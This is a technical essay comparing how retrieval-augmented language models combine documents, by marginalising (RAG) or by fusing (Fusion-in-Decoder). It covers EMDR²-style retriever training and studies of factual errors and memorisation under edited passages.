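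A low ceiling doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the system outputs the most probable answer even if its probability is low. Suppose a question asks who sat on both of two committees, and each of two pages lists the four members of one committee, with one name in common. With either page, the reader gives each listed name a probability of 0.25. The average gives the shared name 0.25 and the other six names 0.125 each, so RAG-Sequence outputs the right name, but with a low probability.

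Hinton (2002) pointed out in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* that a mixture of models, which averages their probabilities, can't be sharper than the models in it. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them can give a much sharper result, because each model can rule out different options. In the committee example, multiplying would give the shared name a probability of 1. It wouldn't help with the two opening dates, because "ten" is more probable than "five" under both pages. A fused decoder doesn't have to average or multiply, because it computes its prediction from the contents of the documents rather than from separate predictions for each document.

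Because of this ceiling, RAG-Sequence can give "five" a probability of 0.8 only if the reader gives it at least 0.8 with one of the two pages alone. Neither page contains both dates, so the missing date must have come from the reader's memory or a guess. When no single document supports the answer, a confident correct answer from RAG-Sequence is therefore evidence that the reader did not rely on the documents alone. A fused reader can be confident and faithful on such a question, but it can also use its memory, and its probability can't be used to tell whether it did.

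RAG-Token only partly escapes the ceiling. "Five" is a single token, and RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence give the same probability for one-token answers, so RAG-Token also answers "ten". RAG-Token does better if the reader writes out the dates first, as in "1889, 1894, five". Suppose the reader, given either page, assigns a probability of 0.9 to that page's date and 0.1 to the other date, then 0.9 to "five" once both dates are written. RAG-Token then scores the sequence at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, about 0.23, compared with 0.08 for RAG-Sequence. A fused reader that assigns 0.9 to each token scores it at 0.73. RAG-Token can combine documents through the words it has already written, but not within the prediction of a single token. Readers trained on Natural Questions had little chance to learn to write out intermediate facts, because the version in use keeps only answers of up to five tokens.

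Lewis and colleagues show RAG-Token combining documents in a *Jeopardy!* clue for "Hemingway". When the model wrote "Sun", most of the probability came from a document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. When it began writing *A Farewell to Arms*, most came from another document, which names that novel. After the first token of each title, the documents' shares evened out. BART could complete the titles without any documents, so it seems that a document prompted each title and the model finished it from memory.

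### How much more accurate fusing was

With the larger T5 model, FiD had an exact-match score of 51.4 on Natural Questions, compared with 44.5 for RAG-Sequence. On TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts, FiD scored 67.6 and RAG-Sequence scored 56.8.

The two systems differ in much more than how they combine documents. FiD's reader was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, while RAG's was a BART model with 406 million. FiD also read 100 passages per question, compared with 50 for RAG-Sequence. But RAG had the advantage of training its question encoder on the task, whereas FiD kept its retriever fixed.

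Model size doesn't account for the lead, because FiD with a 220-million-parameter T5 still scored 48.2 and 65.0. The number of passages doesn't seem to account for it either. In *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021) ran the smaller FiD with 50 passages and got 48.3 and 66.3, although they extended short passages with neighbouring text. The difference between T5 and BART could still contribute to the lead, as could many details of training.

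Changing the retriever can also shift such scores by several points. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) reports FiD results with a retriever trained to imitate the reader's attention. With the larger T5, FiD scored 54.7 on Natural Questions and 73.3 on TriviaQA, 3.3 and 5.7 points above the original FiD.

The choice of retriever seems to matter more for marginalising than for fusing. With BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, the larger FiD scored 44.1 on Natural Questions, while RAG-Sequence scored 31.8 on the development set. One likely reason is that RAG uses the retriever's scores as weights, so a poor ranking affects the answer even when the right passage is retrieved.

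### The same model used both ways

Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the method. They trained T5 with each method. Their marginalising version, Individual Top-k, uses the RAG-Sequence formula. Their fusing version, Joint Top-k, is FiD with an extra term that increases the decoder's attention to passages with high retrieval probabilities. This term also allows training to adjust the retriever.

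| T5 size | Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (220 million) | Individual Top-k, marginalising | 45.9 | 56.3 |
| Base (220 million) | Joint Top-k, fusing | 49.2 | 64.8 |
| Large (770 million) | Individual Top-k, marginalising | 48.1 | 59.6 |
| Large (770 million) | Joint Top-k, fusing | 51.4 | 68.3 |

At each model size, both systems started from the same T5 and retriever. They searched the same 21 million passages and trained for ten epochs with the same batch size and learning rate.

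The set-ups still don't match exactly, because Individual Top-k updated both of the retriever's encoders, while Joint Top-k updated only the question encoder, as updating the other had not helped in early experiments. As a result, Individual Top-k had the better retriever. At the base size, its top 20 passages contained the answer to 84.0% of Natural Questions, compared with 81.8% for Joint Top-k. This should have favoured marginalising, so it can't explain why fusing did better.

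The extra attention term favoured fusing, but it added at most about one point, and the original FiD, which lacks this term, also beat Individual Top-k. The number of passages may also have differed, because Sachan, Patwary and colleagues chose it for each system on the development set. Decoding differed too, since Individual Top-k generated one candidate answer from each document and picked the one with the highest weighted average.

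Every score comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. At the base size, the gaps are about 120 of 3,610 questions on Natural Questions and 960 of 11,313 on TriviaQA. The large models have almost the same gaps, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

The results also help to show how much of FiD's lead over RAG came from differences other than fusing. The large Individual Top-k model beat RAG-Sequence by 3.6 points on Natural Questions, though both use the same formula. Sachan, Patwary and colleagues attribute this gain to a better starting retriever, a stronger reader and the training of both encoders. About half of FiD's 6.9-point lead on Natural Questions may therefore have come from such differences. On TriviaQA, most of FiD's 10.8-point lead remains, since Joint Top-k beat Individual Top-k by 8.7 points.

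### What more passages add

When Izacard and Grave increased the number of passages from 10 to 100, FiD's accuracy rose by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA. For most models that copy their answers from the passages, accuracy had peaked at 10 to 20 passages. Joint Top-k also improved with more passages, whereas Individual Top-k sometimes got worse.

That decline is puzzling, because RAG-Sequence had kept improving up to 50 documents. One possible cause is that Sachan, Patwary and colleagues divided the retriever's scores by about 28 before converting them to probabilities, so that one or two documents wouldn't get nearly all the weight. Flatter weights also give irrelevant documents a larger share, which moves the average further below its ceiling.

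FiD's gains could come just from finding the one useful passage in a longer list, although Izacard and Grave believe they show that models such as T5 are good at combining information from several passages. With DPR, the share of Natural Questions whose answer appears somewhere in the retrieved passages rises from 78.4% for 20 passages to 85.4% for 100. Few of these questions should need two documents, because annotators took the answers from individual Wikipedia pages. The results are good evidence that fusing works even with many irrelevant passages, but they hardly test questions that need more than one document, where the ceiling on an average matters most.

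A fused reader also has to learn to handle many passages at once. When Izacard and Grave trained FiD on 5 passages per question and tested it on 100, it scored 37.8 on the Natural Questions development set, compared with 46.5 when they trained it on 100. Briefly training the first model further on 100 passages raised its score to 45.0. A marginalising reader avoids this problem because it processes one document at a time in both training and use.

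The proportion of useful passages also affects FiD's performance. Akimoto and colleagues trained FiD on sets of ten passages and varied how many supported the answer. On test sets with one useful passage in ten, a model trained on that proportion scored 69.8, while a model trained on three in ten scored 53.9. On test sets with three useful passages in ten, the first model scored 88.6 and the second scored 93.0.

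### Tracing a fused answer to its documents

A common objection to fusing is that it hides which document produced the answer, because the answer's probability has no separate term for each document and attention weights are not a simple substitute.

A Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) reader can also score an answer with one document at a time. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues do this during training. They run their FiD reader on each document separately, multiply the resulting probability of the answer by the document's prior, and use the product as an estimate of the document posterior. A system could do the same after writing a fused answer, with one extra decoder run per document. The encoder wouldn't need to run again, because FiD encodes each document separately.

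These scores show how the reader would answer from each document alone, which may differ from how it answered from all of them together. In the opening-dates example, "five" scores 0.10 with the tower's page and 0.06 with the bridge's page, so neither page seems to support it, even though the fused answer needs both.

Leaving out one document at a time works better here. Without the bridge's page, the probability of "five" falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and without the tower's page it falls to 0.06, so both pages mattered. For each omission, FiD only has to rerun the decoder, whereas a model given a concatenated prompt must also reprocess any passages after the missing one. Tracing an answer to its documents is therefore still possible with fusing, but it takes more computation.

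All the scores in these comparisons measure accuracy, not faithfulness, and the reader could produce many of the correct answers from memory. When Sachan, Reddy and colleagues gave the smaller T5 no documents, it still answered 25.1% of Natural Questions and 27.8% of TriviaQA correctly. Joint Top-k's higher scores therefore don't show that it relied on the passages more than Individual Top-k did.

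## The case for training by marginalising and answering by fusing

A system can marginalise over documents in training and fuse them when it answers. Marginalising lets the retriever learn from answers alone which documents are useful, and fusing lets the reader draw on several at once. EMDR², a training method that Sachan, Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores documents one at a time to train the retriever, while a Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) reader writes the answer from all of them. FiD-RAG, a chatbot design from the same year, similarly pairs a FiD reader with a retriever trained with RAG.

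### One term for the reader and one for the retriever

In RAG, the unknown is a single document, but a FiD reader takes many documents together, so the unknown becomes a set of documents. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues gave the reader 50 passages from a collection of 21 million, which contains about 10^301 possible sets of that size. Keeping only the top 100 passages still leaves about 10^29 sets, too many to sum over.

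They based their approximation on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating an unobserved quantity and updating the model as if the estimate were right. The reader trains on the 50 passages with the highest priors, because it will get passages chosen in the same way when it is in use. The retriever trains on an estimate that also takes the answer into account. To avoid computing the probability of a whole set, they assume that each document contributes to it independently. For each question, training maximises

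$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_k)}_{\text{reader term}}+\underbrace{\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{SG}\big[p_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)\big]\,p_\eta(z_j\mid x)}_{\text{retriever term}}$$

The reader term is the log-probability of the reference answer when the reader has all k documents, as in FiD. The retriever term is the logarithm of the RAG-Sequence formula, with the same reader scoring the answer from one document at a time. SG (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed number. Without it, the retriever term would also train the reader to answer from single documents, which it never does in use. The stop-gradient also saves time and memory.

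The effect on the retriever becomes clearer from the derivative of the retriever term with respect to s_j, the retriever's score for document j:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j}\;\propto\;p(z_j\mid x,y)-p_\eta(z_j\mid x)$$

A document's score rises when its posterior exceeds its prior. When the reader answers from memory regardless of the document, the two are equal, so the scores don't change. The retriever therefore learns only from questions where the choice of document affects the reader, which favours this method for faithfulness. However, the reader term still trains the reader on questions it answers from memory.

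Scoring documents one at a time causes problems when a question needs two of them. In the earlier example about the years between the two landmarks' openings, "five" had a probability of 0.10 with the tower's page and 0.06 with the bridge's page. Suppose a third page, about another landmark that took five years to build, leads the reader to give "five" a probability of 0.30. With equal priors of 0.33, the posteriors are 0.22 for the tower's page, 0.13 for the bridge's page and 0.65 for the irrelevant page. Training would then lower the scores of both pages that the question needs.

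### How much the combination gained

EMDR² had higher exact-match scores than systems that used only one of the two methods or trained the retriever separately. All the systems below have a T5 reader with 220 million parameters.

| System | How the retriever learns | How the reader answers | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Top-k | Marginalising | Marginalising | 45.9 | 56.3 |
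| Joint Top-k | Through the fused reader's attention | Fusing | 49.2 | 64.8 |
| Best FiD baseline | Separately, with labelled passages | Fusing | 50.4 | 68.8 |
| EMDR² | Marginalising | Fusing | 52.5 | 71.4 |

On Natural Questions, EMDR² answered about 76 more of the 3,610 questions correctly than the best FiD baseline, and each result comes from one training run. On WebQuestions, a smaller set of Google queries, EMDR² scored 48.7 and the same baseline scored 46.8.

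Retrieval seems to have improved far more, but the size of the gain depends on the starting retriever. On the Natural Questions development set, the share of questions with the answer in the top 50 passages rose from 66.4% to 86.3% when EMDR² started from a retriever that had never been trained on labelled passages. The best FiD baseline's retriever, which had been trained on them, already scored 84.5%. When Sachan, Reddy and colleagues started EMDR² from that retriever, it also finished at 86.3%. This is strong evidence that training on answers can replace training on labelled passages, but much weaker evidence that it produces a better retriever.

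In one of their examples, the question is when Nintendo was founded. Before this training, the top passage described Ape, Inc., a company founded in 1989. Afterwards, it was a passage about Nintendo that gives the date, 23 September 1889, so a reader could at least answer faithfully from it.

### What two failed objectives show

Sachan, Reddy and colleagues also tried two replacements for the retriever term. The first, which can be called the answer-free objective, ignores the answer and sums the logarithms of the documents' priors. This sum is highest when every retrieved document has the same prior, so the objective trains the retriever to stop telling documents apart. The second, the uniform-prior objective, trains the retriever to match the reader's preferences. Each document's target is the reader's single-document probability for it divided by the sum of those probabilities across the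 retrieved documents, regardless of how the retriever ranked them.

| Development-set exact match | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 50.4 | 71.1 | 49.9 |
| Uniform-prior objective | 49.9 | 69.6 | 28.8 |
| Answer-free objective | 14.1 | 11.9 | 28.0 |
| FiD with a DPR retriever | 47.3 | 65.5 | 46.0 |
| T5 without documents | 26.0 | 26.7 | 31.0 |

The answer-free objective was designed to harm the retriever, so its failure was expected, but it surprisingly did worse than T5 with no documents. Evidently, a fused reader can't be relied on to answer from its parameters when given 50 bad passages.

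The uniform-prior objective nearly matched EMDR² on two datasets but did far worse on WebQuestions, which has only 3,417 training questions, compared with 79,168 in Natural Questions. Sachan, Reddy and colleagues did not explain this. One possible cause, judging from the formulas, is how the objectives behave when the reader gives the answer the same probability with every document. EMDR² then doesn't update the retriever, but the uniform-prior objective pushes all the documents towards equal scores. This would happen on questions that the reader can answer from memory or can't answer at all, and it would make the retriever worse. With so few training questions, the useful ones might not be enough to correct it.

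A later comparison in *Atlas* makes this less certain. It tests four losses for training a retriever alongside a FiD reader with three billion parameters, namely EMDR², perplexity distillation, a loss based on the reader's attention, and a leave-one-out loss. Perplexity distillation is essentially the uniform-prior objective, and it tended to be more stable than EMDR². With 64 training examples per task, average scores on three tasks ranged from 43.0 to 45.7 across the four losses, compared with 42.2 when the retriever stayed fixed during pre-training. With 1,024 examples, they ranged from 49.6 to 51.4, compared with 51.1 for the fixed retriever. No loss was consistently best. Training the retriever on the task itself mattered more, since keeping it fixed at that stage lowered scores by about three points.

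The leave-one-out loss scores each document by removing it from the full set, rather than by using it alone, and gives the most credit to the documents whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. In the opening-dates example, suppose that the fused reader ignores the irrelevant page, so that "five" keeps its probability of 0.90 without that page but falls, as before, to 0.06 without the tower's page and 0.10 without the bridge's. The retriever's targets become 0.60 for the tower's page, 0.36 for the bridge's and 0.04 for the irrelevant one, so both necessary pages gain. The loss has the usual weakness of leave-one-out tests, which is that if two pages gave the tower's date, neither would get much credit. It also takes more computation than perplexity distillation, which is one reason the final Atlas model uses the latter. The three tasks in the comparison mostly need one document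 each, so they were a weak test of the leave-one-out loss's advantage.

### Marginalising over sets of evidence

When a question needs several pieces of evidence, a system can also marginalise directly over sets of them if it first narrows down the candidates. Ni, Gardner and Dasigi (2021) did this for the IIRC dataset in *Mitigating False-Negative Contexts in Multi-Document Question Answering with Retrieval Marginalization*. Each of its 13,000 questions comes with one Wikipedia paragraph, and the information missing from that paragraph is usually in articles it links to.

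Annotators may mark one set of sentences as the evidence when others would do as well. For a question about who won the duel at Weehawken, the marked sentence describes Aaron Burr shooting Alexander Hamilton. Another sentence in Hamilton's article also reports that Burr shot him, and so does Burr's article. In a sample of 50 answerable questions, more than half had such an alternative in the same article. Ordinary training on the labels penalises a retriever for finding these alternatives.

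The system first selects articles, then takes at most one sentence from each, with the option of taking none. It joins the sentences and gives them to a reader. The probability of an answer is

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{C\in S}p(C\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,C)$$

where C is a set of sentences and S is a short list of the most probable sets. This is the RAG-Sequence formula with sets in place of documents, and the reader fuses the sentences within each set. The average still can't exceed its largest term, but a single term can now contain both opening dates. Ni and colleagues added this formula to the usual training on labelled evidence instead of replacing it.

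The F1 score on IIRC rose from 47.9 to 50.6. About half of that gain, 1.4 points, came from an extra loss that trained the reader to label a question unanswerable when the evidence was inadequate. Ni and colleagues then looked at 50 questions that only the marginalising version got right and 50 that only the other version got right. The marginalising version had used evidence outside the annotations in 12 of its 50 questions, and the other version in two of its 50.

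Such evidence may support the answer faithfully or match it only by luck. For a question about when a football club was founded, the annotated evidence is a sentence stating that Lincoln City formed in 1884. The system instead found a sentence containing the phrase "the club's 1884 inception", which supports the answer equally well. For a question about whether the singer Lucinda Williams released any studio albums, the system answered "yes" from a sentence about a band that refers to her in a song on its own studio album. Ni and colleagues list this as alternative evidence, but the album isn't hers, so the sentence doesn't support the answer, even though the answer is correct.

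The training procedure makes such matches likely. If the answer is a name or phrase, a set counts as valid when it contains that text. If the answer is a number, a set counts when arithmetic on its numbers gives the right result, so any two years five apart would pass for the opening-dates question. For yes/no and unanswerable questions, every set counts. The full system also improved most on these two types over one with separately trained parts, by 10.2 and 12.6 points of F1, while its score on answers copied from the text was 1.2 points lower. Ni and colleagues say the gains came because word overlap can't guide retrieval on these questions. They may well be right, but for the same reason the training can't reject a poor match.

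The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia pages. Marginalising raised answer F1 from 67.1 to 71.2 but lowered F1 for identifying the annotated evidence from 63.1 to 60.7. The system may have found good evidence that annotators missed, or it may have become better at answering from poor evidence. Checking whether each chosen set of evidence entails the answer, and whether editing that set changes the answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

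### Sampling whole lists of documents

Later methods estimate the sum over sets by drawing samples. Zamani and Bendersky (2024), in *Stochastic RAG*, object that training on one document at a time is unlike the way most systems answer. They treat retrieval as drawing k documents in turn without putting any back:

$$p(d_1,\dots,d_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(d_i\mid x)}{1-\sum_{j<i}p(d_j\mid x)}$$

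To draw a list, the system adds random noise to every document's score and takes the top k. If the tower's page has a probability of 0.5, the bridge's page 0.3 and an irrelevant page 0.2, the chance of drawing the tower's page and then the bridge's is 0.5 × (0.3/0.5), or 0.3. The reader answers from the whole list, so documents that are useful only together can share the credit.

Zamani and Bendersky applied this to a version of FiD that also names its source documents. With a three-billion-parameter T5, its KILT score rose from 51.1 to 53.0 on Natural Questions and from 29.2 to 31.1 on HotpotQA. KILT scores count an answer only if the top-ranked pages are exactly the ones that annotators marked. This is stricter than exact match, but it doesn't test whether the reader used those pages. Training maximised the KILT score itself, so this retriever did not learn from answers alone.

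Shi, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization*, replace the random draw with a language model that reads 20 passages and writes an ordered list of the best five. A second model answers from a prompt that concatenates those five. For each training question, the system samples eight lists and weights each by the probability the second model gives the reference answer. Both models then train on the weighted lists. Shi and colleagues report improvements of 5–15% in exact match and F1 over the best earlier systems on five datasets.

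Related methods differ mainly in what they randomise. *Gumbel Reranking* (2025) applies a random mask that limits the reader's attention to k documents. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) draws lists as Zamani and Bendersky do, but over several rounds of retrieval. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) randomly varies the question's vector and rewards the versions that retrieve useful passages. It leaves the reader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unchanged. Across seven datasets, the reader's average F1 was 40.76 before the retriever was trained, 40.80 after training on relevance labels, 40.86 after training on answers, and 41.10 after training on both. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since each was run only once.

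The original method also works with a larger reader. In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and a retriever using three methods that treat a single passage as the latent variable. They then froze the retriever and trained the reader further on ten concatenated passages. This raised exact match by 0.6 to 3.0 points on Natural Questions and by 0.9 to 3.3 on TriviaQA. Some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than from fusing.

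### Why better training scores need not mean more faithful answers

Cao and colleagues describe their system's answers on one dataset as "contextually faithful", but their evidence is a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer without checking the answer against the passages. The other experiments measure whether answers are correct, or whether retrieval found a passage that contains the answer or that annotators had marked. None compares how much the reader relies on its documents before and after this kind of training.

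That comparison is worth making because a model can answer from memory. Suppose the second model in Shi and colleagues' system has memorised both opening dates and gives "five" a probability of 0.9 whatever passages it receives. A list of five irrelevant passages then gets as much weight as one with both pages. The model also trains on the irrelevant list, so it is trained to give the right answer from documents that don't support it. Freezing the reader, as Liu and colleagues did, prevents this, although answers from memory still reward their retriever.

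A small manual check in *Atlas* suggests that the concern is real. Of 50 correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions, 28% came with retrieved passages that contained nothing obviously helpful, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. The index swap showed that the finished Atlas model can follow its documents closely, but that test covered only one of the four retriever losses. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) trains the reader by reinforcement learning with faithfulness to the retrieved context as an explicit goal, rather than relying on faithfulness to follow from correct answers.

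## What direct comparisons of faithfulness found

Two early studies compared marginalising and fusing on measures closer to faithfulness than exact match. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, had people judge whether chatbots' replies contained factual errors. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, changed the answer in every retrieved passage and recorded which answer the reader model then gave. Both comparisons used BART and T5 readers with fewer than a billion parameters. Fusing had the better main result in both, but the systems differed in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage came from fusing.

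### Factual errors in conversation

Shuster and colleagues built chatbots that search Wikipedia before each reply. They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one participant, the "wizard", could consult Wikipedia. Human raters judged systems that all used the same BART reader, with about 400 million parameters, in conversations about topics absent from the training data.

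FiD's fixed retriever is a weakness in conversation. The retriever, DPR, was trained on short questions, but here it had to search using several turns of chat. On new topics, the sentence that the human wizard had used appeared in DPR's top five passages only 11.1% of the time. Training DPR as part of a RAG model raised this to 33.7%. FiD-RAG combines this RAG-trained retriever with a FiD reader.

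Researchers from the same lab rated 100 replies from each system. They saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and its source, and the one retrieved document that shared the most words with the system's reply. They judged whether any of the reply was factually incorrect (Shuster and colleagues call this hallucination) and whether it contained some correct knowledge. They could also answer "unclear".

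| System | Documents | Factual error | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In one conversation, BART without retrieval wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token and FiD-RAG both correctly gave his birth year as 1977.

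With only 100 replies per system, chance could produce some of these gaps. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

| Comparison of error rates | Gap (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone and RAG-Token with 25 documents | 46.7 | 12.2 |
| FiD-RAG with 25 documents and with 5 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
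| RAG-Token and FiD-RAG, 5 documents | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence, 5 documents | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| RAG-Token with 25 documents and with 5 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| RAG-Token and FiD-RAG, 25 documents | 1.7 | 11.2 |
| RAG-Sequence and FiD-RAG, 5 documents | 1.7 | 7.8 |

Retrieval clearly helps, and the rise in FiD-RAG's errors with 25 documents is probably real. FiD-RAG's lead over RAG-Token is borderline. Shuster and colleagues rated nine systems, and among the 36 possible pairs, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The ratings don't distinguish RAG-Sequence from FiD-RAG.

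The true margins are probably a little wider, because the totals presumably exclude the "unclear" verdicts. A rate of 68.2% is impossible with exactly 100 verdicts. Another sign of noise is that RAG-Token's error rate rose from 17.0% to 20.9% when Shuster and colleagues gave it a better method of ranking documents, although more of its replies contained correct knowledge.

Like the ratings of RAG's *Jeopardy!* clues, these ratings measure factual accuracy, not whether the documents support the reply. FiD-RAG generated the claim that Henry "is the current manager of French club Monaco". He had since left, but the claim agreed with Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia, which was made while he was still manager. The raters also saw only one of the retrieved documents, so they couldn't properly check a reply that combined several.

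Conversation is also an easier setting for marginalising than multi-document questions are. A chatbot can choose to mention a fact that a single document states in full, but a system asked how many years separate two openings needs both dates, which may be in different documents.

### Overlap with the source

Shuster and colleagues also computed Knowledge F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia text the human wizard used. The scores below are for BART as the reader with five retrieved documents.

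| System | Retriever trained on the task | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | – | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| FiD | No | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| RAG-Token | Yes | 22.5 | 20.8 |
| FiD-RAG | Yes | 29.6 | 27.8 |

FiD and RAG-Token scored about the same, and giving FiD a trained retriever (FiD-RAG) added 8.1 points on familiar topics. The fairest comparison of fusing and marginalising is between FiD-RAG and RAG-Token, since both have a trained retriever. FiD-RAG, which fuses the documents, scored about seven points higher.

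That lead depends heavily on the set-up. With a T5 reader of 770 million parameters, it shrank to 1.9 points on familiar topics and 4.2 on new ones. It was also smaller against RAG-Sequence, which scored 27.9 on the validation set's familiar topics, compared with 30.0 for FiD-RAG trained with 20 documents per reply. When RAG-Token and FiD-RAG both trained and answered with five documents from all of Wikipedia, RAG-Token scored higher, at 26.0 to 22.1.

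Adding documents at answer time lowered scores most for FiD-RAG, the model that fuses them. On familiar topics in the validation set, going from 5 documents to 50 cut FiD-RAG's score from 27.7 to 18.0 and RAG-Token's from 26.0 to 23.9, while RAG-Sequence's barely changed (27.9 to 27.8). With 100 documents, FiD-RAG scored 15.9, below the 17.7 that BART scored with no documents.

Some of this fall may come from the mismatch between training and use that Izacard and Grave found in FiD. The mismatch doesn't affect RAG-Sequence. These scores suggest that RAG-Sequence had its best chance of beating FiD-RAG with 25 documents, but nobody rated its replies with that many.

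Knowledge F1 is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. It compares an answer with the text a person chose, not the text the retriever supplied, so a chatbot that accurately reports another fact found in its documents gets a low score. Across the nine rated systems, its correlation with the rate of factual errors was −0.95, but BART alone is far from the other systems on both measures, which strengthens that correlation.

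### Changing the answer in one passage

Editing the documents tests more directly whether a model relies on them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the memorisation ratio for this purpose in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They trained T5 to answer Natural Questions from a single retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. One edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

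In the version of this experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the model gave the old answer 17% of the time and the new one 47% of the time, a memorisation ratio of 27%. The other 36% of its answers matched neither. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and found that almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, after they changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth of the 40 were variants of the old or new answer that exact match had missed.

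The ratio was 27.1% for development questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, but 1.5% for the rest. For the first group, it rose from below 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Shuster and colleagues found a similar effect in conversation, where enlarging a RAG-Token reader from 400 million to 3 billion parameters lowered its Knowledge F1 from 23.2 to 20.2.

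The more often the training passages contained the answer, the lower the model's memorization ratio was, probably because a reader trained on passages without the answer can lower its loss only by memorizing answers. Longpre and colleagues found that adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio for familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9% and raised exact match on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0. Ju and colleagues built their much larger collection of edited passages partly for this kind of training.

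### Changing the answer in every passage

Chen and colleagues extended the test to several passages and to two readers, a FiD model based on T5 and a RAG-Sequence model based on BART. After retrieval, they replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it with a random entity of the same type. As before, they used only questions that each system had originally answered correctly.

In the table below, "recall" is the share of questions whose answer appeared in the retrieved passages before editing. The "neither" column covers responses that gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

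| Reader | Passages in training / in use | Recall | Old answer | New answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 1 / 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| RAG | 5 / 1 | 62.5% | 10.3% | 65.9% | 23.8% | 13.5% |
| RAG | 5 / 5 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 63.7% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| FiD | 5 / 1 | 72.9% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% |
| FiD | 5 / 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
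| FiD | 100 / 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

With five passages, the ratio was 15.3% for RAG and 4.8% for FiD. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reader memorises less when it doesn't marginalise over passages. Each row covers roughly 1,700 to 2,600 questions, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, RAG gave the new answer more often, in 63.7% of cases against 53.1% for FiD, so by that measure marginalising was more faithful to the edited passages. The two measures disagree because FiD gave neither answer in 44.2% of cases, which the memorisation ratio leaves out. FiD did repeat the old answer less often than RAG.

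It isn't clear what FiD wrote in those cases. With one passage, the same reader gave neither answer only 27.5% of the time, so most of the excess came from adding four more passages. Adding them made almost no difference for RAG. Possibly the extra passages mention other people and places, and a fused reader is more likely to output one of these than an implausible substitute. Some substitutes were very implausible, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" in place of the name of the team that the Detroit Lions played at Thanksgiving.

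Training may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues trained the five-passage FiD themselves, one question at a time because of limited memory, whereas the 100-passage version came from FiD's developers. They also trained 20- and 50-passage versions, which gave the new answer only about 50% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the developers' version. A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because when Longpre and colleagues checked their own edits, the person reading the passage picked out the new answer in only 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original answer in unedited passages.

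### Why the gap may not come from fusing

The most informative comparison gives each model only one passage at answer time, so neither has multiple documents to combine. The memorisation ratio was still 13.5% for RAG and 4.2% for FiD, almost the same gap as with five passages. The difference must therefore come mainly from what the readers had learned, rather than from how they combined documents when answering.

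Fusing could still be responsible through its effect on training. When FiD trains on five passages, it can find the answer if any of them contains it. A marginalising reader has to produce the answer from each passage separately, so it is partly trained to give answers that the passage doesn't contain. Useful passages influence its training most, because they make the answer more probable, but the others still have some influence. This would fit Longpre and colleagues' finding about useless training passages, although neither study isolated the effect.

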